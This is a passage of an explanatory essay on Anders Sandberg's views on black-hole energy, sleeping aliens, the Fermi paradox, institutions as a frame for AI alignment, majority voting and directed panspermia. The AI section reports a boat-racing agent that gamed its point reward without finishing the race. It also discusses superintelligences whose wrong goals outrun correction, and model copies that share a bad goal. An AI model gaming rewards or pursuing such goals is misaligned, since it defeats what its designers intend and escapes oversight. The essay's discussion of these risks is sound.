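| Feeding it to a non-spinning black hole | 6% | 1.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁶⁸ |
| Feeding it to the fastest-spinning black hole | 42% | 7.5 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |
| All its mass-energy | 100% | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 7 × 10⁶⁹ |

A real computer would manage fewer, because a radiator has to be warmer than the sky to lose heat to it.

Matter falling towards a black hole forms a spinning disc. Friction heats the disc, and collectors around it could capture the radiation. The closer the matter can orbit before it plunges in, the more energy it releases. By the last stable orbit, it has released 1 − √(8/9), or about 6 per cent, of its mass as energy if the black hole doesn't spin, and 1 − 1/√3, or about 42 per cent, if the black hole spins as fast as possible.

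On the podcast, Sandberg says black holes would make usable the 99.3 per cent of the Sun's mass that fusion does not convert to energy. The year before, he had told 80,000 Hours that the yield was "almost up to 40%", a better figure for infalling matter. The rest of the matter's energy adds to the hole's mass. Some of that energy can be recovered from the hole's spin, which can hold up to 29 per cent of the hole's mass-energy. Light that passes a spinning hole in the right way comes out stronger, and a mirror around the hole would reflect it back repeatedly until the device became what physicists call a black hole bomb.

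An ideal disc followed by ideal recovery of the spin energy would yield about 59 per cent. The rest would come out as Hawking radiation, the faint heat that a black hole gives off. A hole with the Sun's mass emits about 10⁻²⁸ watts and would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. It wouldn't start to shrink for a few hundred billion years, because until then it would absorb more heat from the sky than it emits. Theorists have proposed ways to mine a hole faster, but nobody knows whether anyone could build them.

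Sandberg's 99.3 per cent is therefore too high for any ordinary power station, but his main point stands. Black holes could yield up to 60 times as much energy as fusion, and burnt-out stars would serve just as well as fuel. He thinks "history actually really begins" when the last star dies.

### Are aliens waiting for the cold?

People used to tell Sandberg that advanced aliens can't exist, because they would have enclosed the stars or switched them off to save fuel. But the 0.07 per cent figure shows that a patient civilisation loses very little by letting its stars burn. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković also suggested that aliens might be aestivating, or sleeping through the hot season, until the universe is cold enough for efficient computing.

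The final temperature is 10³⁰ times lower than today's, so by Landauer's formula a joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. By that estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth could power more computing in the far future than that of the observable universe could today.

The practical gain is much smaller than 10³⁰, because at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin a civilisation the size of a galaxy supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. The paper gives about 10⁻⁸ kelvin as a more realistic temperature, which the universe will reach in some 270 billion years. At that temperature, the gain is a factor of about 270 million.

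Sleeping civilisations can explain the silent sky only if early civilisations also spread widely, solved their internal conflicts and held their territory, and at least some chose to wait without leaving obvious traces. The explanation could fail if a single group did not wait. Sandberg and his colleagues suppose that the sleepers would leave machines behind to stop newcomers from wasting resources. Astronomers could look for signs of this, such as a civilisation preventing galaxy collisions that fling matter into empty space. They see no such engineering, which counts against the existence of sleepers who want to save as much mass-energy as possible.

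The hypothesis has a more serious problem in its thermodynamics. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) accept Landauer's limit but deny that it gives a reason to wait. The argument for waiting assumes that a computer must dump its entropy into the background radiation. But any system that isn't yet at maximum entropy can take in more, and today's universe is full of such systems.

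An ideal engine running between a kilogram of water at 77°C and another at 27°C could power the erasure of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ bits before the two reached the same temperature. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so waiting for the sky to cool wouldn't increase it.

Waiting helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference, leaving the sky as the only cold thing. The benefit of waiting is then enormous, but to get all of it the civilisation must wait for the final temperature. If it draws on each small drop in the sky's temperature along the way, it gets almost nothing, because halving the size of each drop quarters its yield but only doubles the number of drops. Even at that stage, it could avoid some of the waiting by sealing off boxes of background radiation and using them as new reservoirs. Aliens in a cooling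 universe therefore have a reason to seize as much matter as possible, which would make it hard for them to stay unnoticed.

Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly. The 2017 paper contains a hint of the problem, in a footnote about large black holes already being far colder than the sky. A black hole of a billion solar masses is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, so a civilisation that needed a cold place to dump its heat wouldn't have to wait for one.

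The reply assumes ideal machines and leaves out several effects of cosmic expansion. A real machine would leak some heat into the sky, and waiting does help with that. But Sandberg and his co-authors don't seem to have published an answer. *Slysh haloes* (2026), which proposes a search for the waste heat of very cold computers, still lists the objection and gives no position on whether aliens should wait.

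### Common, rare or absent

Sandberg puts the probability that a technologically advanced alien civilisation exists at "almost one", but he doesn't expect to meet any for a few billion years. He thinks most life gets stuck as simple single cells, which would leave civilisations very far apart.

This seems to conflict with *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which he wrote with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. They started from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. People usually use a single best guess for each factor, which hides the fact that some factors are uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude.

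Suppose a galaxy has 10¹¹ suitable planets, and the fraction on which life begins is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10²⁰. The average number of planets with life is 50,000, but there is a 50 per cent chance that life is so rare that the galaxy almost certainly has none. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used full ranges for all the factors and accounted for the lack of any detected sign of aliens, they put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent.

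Both views can be true if "exists" covers the whole universe, which is probably much larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. But if there is at least a 39 per cent chance that the observable universe is otherwise empty, there is at most a 61 per cent chance that it contains anyone for us to meet. Sandberg's few billion years make more sense as an estimate of how long contact would take if someone is there.

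That timescale resembles one from a model by Robin Hanson, a co-author of the reply on waiting aliens. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says he is fond of the model and nearly thought of it himself. Hanson supposes that some "grabby" civilisations expand quickly and prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy. Humans must then have appeared in a region these civilisations haven't reached, which would explain why we see no sign of them and why we arrived so early in the universe's history. Sandberg objects that the argument doesn't explain why we aren't among the far more numerous beings who might live after contact. He advises against relying much on this kind of reasoning.

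If life is rare, the silence is also less worrying for humanity. In his online guide to the 2018 paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg says the silence favours an early "great filter", meaning that the hardest obstacle comes before intelligence appears. If so, the silence is no special reason to think that civilisations usually destroy themselves.

His view that life gets stuck draws on the "hard steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Suppose intelligence requires n evolutionary steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t rises as tⁿ. On the rare planets that succeed, the last step therefore tends to come late, on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into a period that may last 5.5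 billion, which would fit four or five hard steps.

Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged this model in *Science Advances* in 2025. They argued that complex cells, animals and humans may have appeared when they did because the Earth had only then become suitable for them, for instance once the air held enough oxygen. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first success may have prevented a second. Their argument weakens the inference from humanity's late arrival to a nearly empty universe, though it doesn't show that complex life evolves easily. Sandberg would need other evidence that most life stays single-celled.

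## How does he think civilisation should handle AI, suffering risks and the spread of life?

When Greenberg asks whether a global civilisation can be virtuous, Sandberg replies that humanity can't be yet. Someone who rescues a wounded soldier from a battlefield is helpful but not brave if he is too deaf and short-sighted to notice the fighting. To have a virtue, an agent must understand its situation, think about what it could do, and choose a good action for good reasons. Humanity as a whole does none of this, so Sandberg thinks it is as mistaken to call it unwise as to call it wise.

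Toby Ord, his co-author on a paper about the Fermi paradox, does talk about humanity in this way. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord compares it to an adolescent and treats patience and prudence as virtues that a civilisation can lack. It makes sense to tell an adolescent to be more patient, but if Sandberg is right, nobody can act on that advice for humanity until people build institutions that can.

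He is somewhat optimistic that they will. A research team can be intellectually honest as a team in how it investigates and decides what to publish, whatever its members privately think. Some virtues may belong only to societies, such as not driving species to extinction. He could have cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Governments learned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, agreed to phase them out for that reason, and eventually all ratified the treaty. That comes close to meeting his conditions, though only for one problem.

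Changing individuals may be harder. In a July 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sandberg recalled a survey in which only 9 per cent of people wanted a hypothetical pill that would make them kinder. He thinks people happily accept a better memory but fear that changing how kind they are would make them someone else.

### AI systems and companies

Sandberg also thinks about AI alignment in terms of institutions. AI systems, companies and markets are complex adaptive systems that people only partly understand. They optimise powerfully and behave in ways nobody planned, so they may do a lot of harm if they have the wrong objective.

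A measure of success can be a poor substitute for what its designers want, as two cases show. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff aggressive sales targets, and between 2009 and 2016 they opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have asked for. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, without ever finishing the race.

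Sandberg hopes that the incentives that keep companies behaving well might be adapted to AI systems, even very alien ones, and that methods from AI safety might become mechanisms inside governments or markets. He says it is "very early days", but he expects AI safety researchers, economists and political scientists to find plenty to work on together.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt and colleagues develop part of this idea in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). They want AI systems to follow legal rules made by legitimate institutions and to borrow courts' methods of interpreting them. Instructions to an AI, like statutes, can't anticipate every case, and judges have centuries of practice in applying rules to situations the drafters didn't foresee. Kolt and colleagues also see legal concepts as models for building trust and cooperation. But companies obey the law in large part because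 of the threat of fines, prison and lost reputation, and it isn't obvious that any of these would deter a program. Developers would still have to solve the alignment problem of making the system care about the law.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejects much of the comparison in his essay "Corporations vs. superintelligences". Companies far outperform individuals on work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. On other tasks they may do little better than their best employee. For example, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "World" team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Because companies consist of people, other people can usually work out what they are doing. A superintelligence might find strategies that nobody would think of, so a mistake in its goals could be fatal before anyone could correct it.

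Correcting Wells Fargo depended on people. Employees complained, reporters at the *Los Angeles Times* investigated, and regulators fined the bank. An AI system has no employees who might object. If Yudkowsky is right, Sandberg's diagnosis still holds, since a wrong objective is dangerous in both cases, but remedies that rely on noticing the harm and punishing it afterwards won't work.

### Law, Liberty and Leviathan

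The book on law and AI that Sandberg mentions to Greenberg is *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, written with Cyril Holm. It is about human autonomy in an age of AI and existential risk. By July 2025 it was 600 pages long, and Sandberg had set *Grand Futures* aside to finish it because its subject felt more urgent.

In the research seminar *Serf's up*, Sandberg (2023) discussed world government, Thomas Hobbes's "Leviathan" (a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace) and Bostrom's "singleton" (a single decision-maker at the top of the world order). Wars, famines and pandemics are partly failures of coordination, and a unified power could impose solutions. But the people living under it might become serfs, as the pun in the seminar's title suggests.

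In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Sandberg describes laws, markets and even queues as tools that extend human thinking. A queue settles who goes first without anyone comparing everybody's needs. AI can extend such tools much further, but until now they have depended on the decisions of independent people. If AI takes over the thinking, producing material welfare may no longer require human autonomy.

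Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why that would be dangerous in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve them weakens, even if no AI ever rebels. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law. Oil states are a partial precedent, since a government that lives on oil revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still serves its citizens, so strong institutions may keep a government serving its people even when it needs them less.

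This objection is more awkward for Sandberg than Yudkowsky's is. Sandberg wants to borrow the methods that restrain companies, and many of those methods work only because companies need customers and staff to cooperate.

Sandberg wants AI to do more than safely carry out what it is asked. He uses the term second-order alignment for AI that also fits with human institutions and preserves autonomy. An AI that made every official's decisions could satisfy each official and still leave nobody able to govern. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield similarly argues in her talk *Alignment is social* that engineers should align AI to social processes and institutions instead of to an individual user. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), the notice for an August discussion, adds that billions go into aligning AI and almost nothing into preparing institutions for it.

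Second-order alignment is harder to test than obedience, because people disagree about which decisions they want to keep. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that future civilisations should perhaps never be free to become cruel or threaten their own existence, but that most other values should stay open. If the Romans had fixed their values permanently, compassion would have counted for little. He doesn't explain who should choose the exceptions.

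### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Sandberg would rather have AI that is reliable than AI that is predictable. A child can't predict everything a good parent will do, but can trust the parent to try to help. An assistant whose every answer is predictable can't offer a new idea. In July 2025 he still wouldn't let an AI book his flights.

He suspects that reliability could rise very quickly once AI passes a certain threshold, and he bases this on work by the mathematician John von Neumann. Early computers used vacuum tubes, which kept failing, and people told von Neumann that a bigger machine would always be broken. He showed that three copies of a component could do the work of one, with a majority vote deciding the output. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

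P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time (p), a majority vote among three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time (P). Taking a majority of three such majorities reduces the error rate to 0.23 per cent, and a third round, with 27 copies in all, reduces it to about 16 in a million. But if each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a vote among three is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and further rounds increase the error rate. In this simple case, voting reduces errors only when p is below a threshold of 50 per cent.

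The gains matter most for long tasks. An AI that makes a fatal mistake in 1 per cent of its steps will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Majority voting among three copies at every step would raise that to 97 per cent.

The calculation assumes that someone can count the votes perfectly. If the counter fails 1 per cent of the time, the final answer is wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Repeated voting stops working altogether if the counter is wrong more than one time in six. Counting is easy when the answers are numbers, but two business plans will never match exactly, so something has to judge which is better. Sandberg suggests using another AI, which can also make mistakes.

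Shared errors are a bigger problem. *Bayes’ Broadsword*, a post on Sandberg's blog, describes the same effect in human groups, where it is known as Condorcet's jury theorem, and notes that the theorem assumes independent votes. Suppose each copy is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but half of those errors come from a blind spot that affects every copy at once. A majority of three is then wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 5 per cent. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they probably share many blind spots. If the training gave them a bad goal, they could all vote for it.

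Sandberg has studied this danger in insurance. He warns on the same blog that insurers who rely on too few risk models will all make the same mistakes, so one bad surprise could bring down a large part of the industry. His favourite example of a reliable system is the internet, which connects many different machines and is designed on the assumption that some are faulty or malicious. For AI, that suggests using models with different designs and training data. He also mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to divide the work between one system that makes plans, a second that only judges them and a third that carries them out, though he thinks some risk would remain.

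Gus Docker, the interviewer, wonders whether reliability might itself be dangerous, since errors help stop AI agents from carrying out long plans. Sandberg agrees that an unreliable AI would remain "a sideshow", and that people might not want reliability to improve too fast. But a safe AI has to be reliably safe. He says nobody knows where the threshold is, and guesses that AI might cross it within a few years.

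### Should people send life to other planets?

Sandberg says suffering might matter morally as much as extinction, or even more, because someone in extreme agony may wish to be dead. If life spreads through the universe, suffering could spread with it. When Greenberg asks which suffering risks worry him most, he brings up directed panspermia, which means deliberately sending microbes to seed life on other worlds. He is "rather bullish" on the idea in general.

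Natural panspermia is the idea that seeds of life drift through space without human help. Sandberg can't remember whether it came from Anaximander or Anaximenes, but it came from another Greek philosopher, Anaxagoras. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius later suggested that the pressure of starlight could push bacterial spores between planets. Sandberg finds natural transfer plausible within a solar system, since rocks from Mars have reached the Earth.

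His co-author on the ethics of seeding is Asher Soryl of the University of Otago, whose name appears in the podcast transcript as "Assiye Süer". *To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg, 2025) contrasts two moral views. For a biocentrist, life is valuable in itself, so seeding dead planets makes the universe better and protects life against a disaster on Earth. A welfarist cares only about the wellbeing of creatures that can feel, and billions of years of evolution might produce an enormous number of miserable ones. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg explains that each author leans towards one of the two views, and that most other moral positions lie in between.

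For a welfarist, the expected value of seeding a planet is roughly the chance that sentient animals evolve, times their number, times their average wellbeing. Only average wellbeing can be negative, so it determines whether seeding is good or bad, while the chance that such animals evolve affects how much is at stake. Sandberg thinks most life remains single-celled, and if he is right, a welfarist has less to fear and less to hope for from seeding. A biocentrist would still count a planet of microbes as a success. But Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes Soryl and Sandberg as writing that genetic modification could speed up evolution on a new planet about a thousandfold.

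Gary O'Brien argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022) that the value of a mission would probably be negative if animals evolved. Wild animals on Earth suffer enormously, and O'Brien traces this to features of evolution that would recur elsewhere. A cod, for instance, can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of a pair's offspring survive to replace them, and the rest die early.

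In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that wild animals' lives are much less likely to be bad overall than many philosophers suppose. The cod example is weaker evidence than it looks, because most cod offspring die as eggs or larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything. O'Brien's conclusion requires that the suffering of animals that can feel outweighs whatever they enjoy, which high mortality alone doesn't show.

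Oskari Sivula is less sure than O'Brien that the answer is no. In 2022 he argued that it depends on which theory of value is correct and on how common life already is in our part of the universe. Seeding adds little if life is common, and may damage what is there, so a biocentrist has far more reason to spread life if it is rare. In *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) suggests that seeding could be humanity's most significant biological footprint in the cosmos.

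Some advocates of seeding accept limits. Claudius Gros's *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016) describes the Genesis project, which would seed planets that will later become uninhabitable, on the grounds that a life can be worth having even though it must end. The project would leave alone any planet that has multicellular life. This rule protects existing creatures from the newcomers, but it doesn't address the welfarist's worry about how the newcomers' descendants will fare.

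Soryl and Sandberg recommend a temporary moratorium on seeding. Nobody can yet predict its outcome, it may be impossible to undo, and no international body controls who may try. They think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough, and Sandberg expects small countries and rich individuals to be able to afford a mission. Greenberg says he has met a billionaire who is working on one.

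Waiting means losing access to some galaxies, since the expansion of the universe carries about three a year out of reach. Soryl and Sandberg estimate that those three contain about a billion potentially habitable planets. The loss is still a tiny fraction of what is available. Ord puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 20 billion, so a delay of a thousand years would forfeit roughly one in seven million. Slow capsules of microbes couldn't catch the departing galaxies anyway. A capsule travelling at the speed of the Voyager probes would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

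The risk of a catastrophe on Earth is a better reason to hurry. On the podcast, Sandberg recommends developing the delivery system now but holding off on launches, so that people could still send out spores if "everything goes pear-shaped". The paper proposes halting development of the technology as well, until there is a clear strategy for avoiding astronomical suffering. That would give up the fallback Sandberg wanted, but it would also avoid creating a system that an impatient billionaire could use. The fallback may be less valuable than it seems, because almost any disaster that killed every human would leave microbes alive, and the Earth should stay habitable for them for about another billion years.

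### Backups of culture

Sandberg hopes that humanity will get better at backing up its culture over the next ten or twenty years, though he isn't confident. Much of the early internet has vanished. A few corporations hold most scientific journals in their data centres, and he wonders what would happen to the files if those companies went bankrupt. He admires the Internet Archive, but finds it strange that so much depends on one private institution with a limited budget. Two months after the episode, attackers knocked the archive offline for several days. It recovered, and by October 2025 it had saved a trillion web pages.

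Backups are an easier form of redundancy than voting, because only one copy has to survive. If three archives each have a 1 per cent chance of losing a file in a given year, the chance that all three lose it that year is one in a million. As with voting, this holds only if the failures are independent. Three copies in one company's data centres could all disappear if the company went bankrupt.

Nobody can tell which records will be useful. Researchers now extract climate data from old ships' logs, and scholars study the business letters of the ancient Sumerians, which would have astonished the Sumerians. Sandberg also thinks the living owe something to those who left such records. He proposes a golden rule for dealing with earlier generations, "treat the past as you want the future to treat you", in a blog post about whether to add an update to the messages aboard the Voyager probes.
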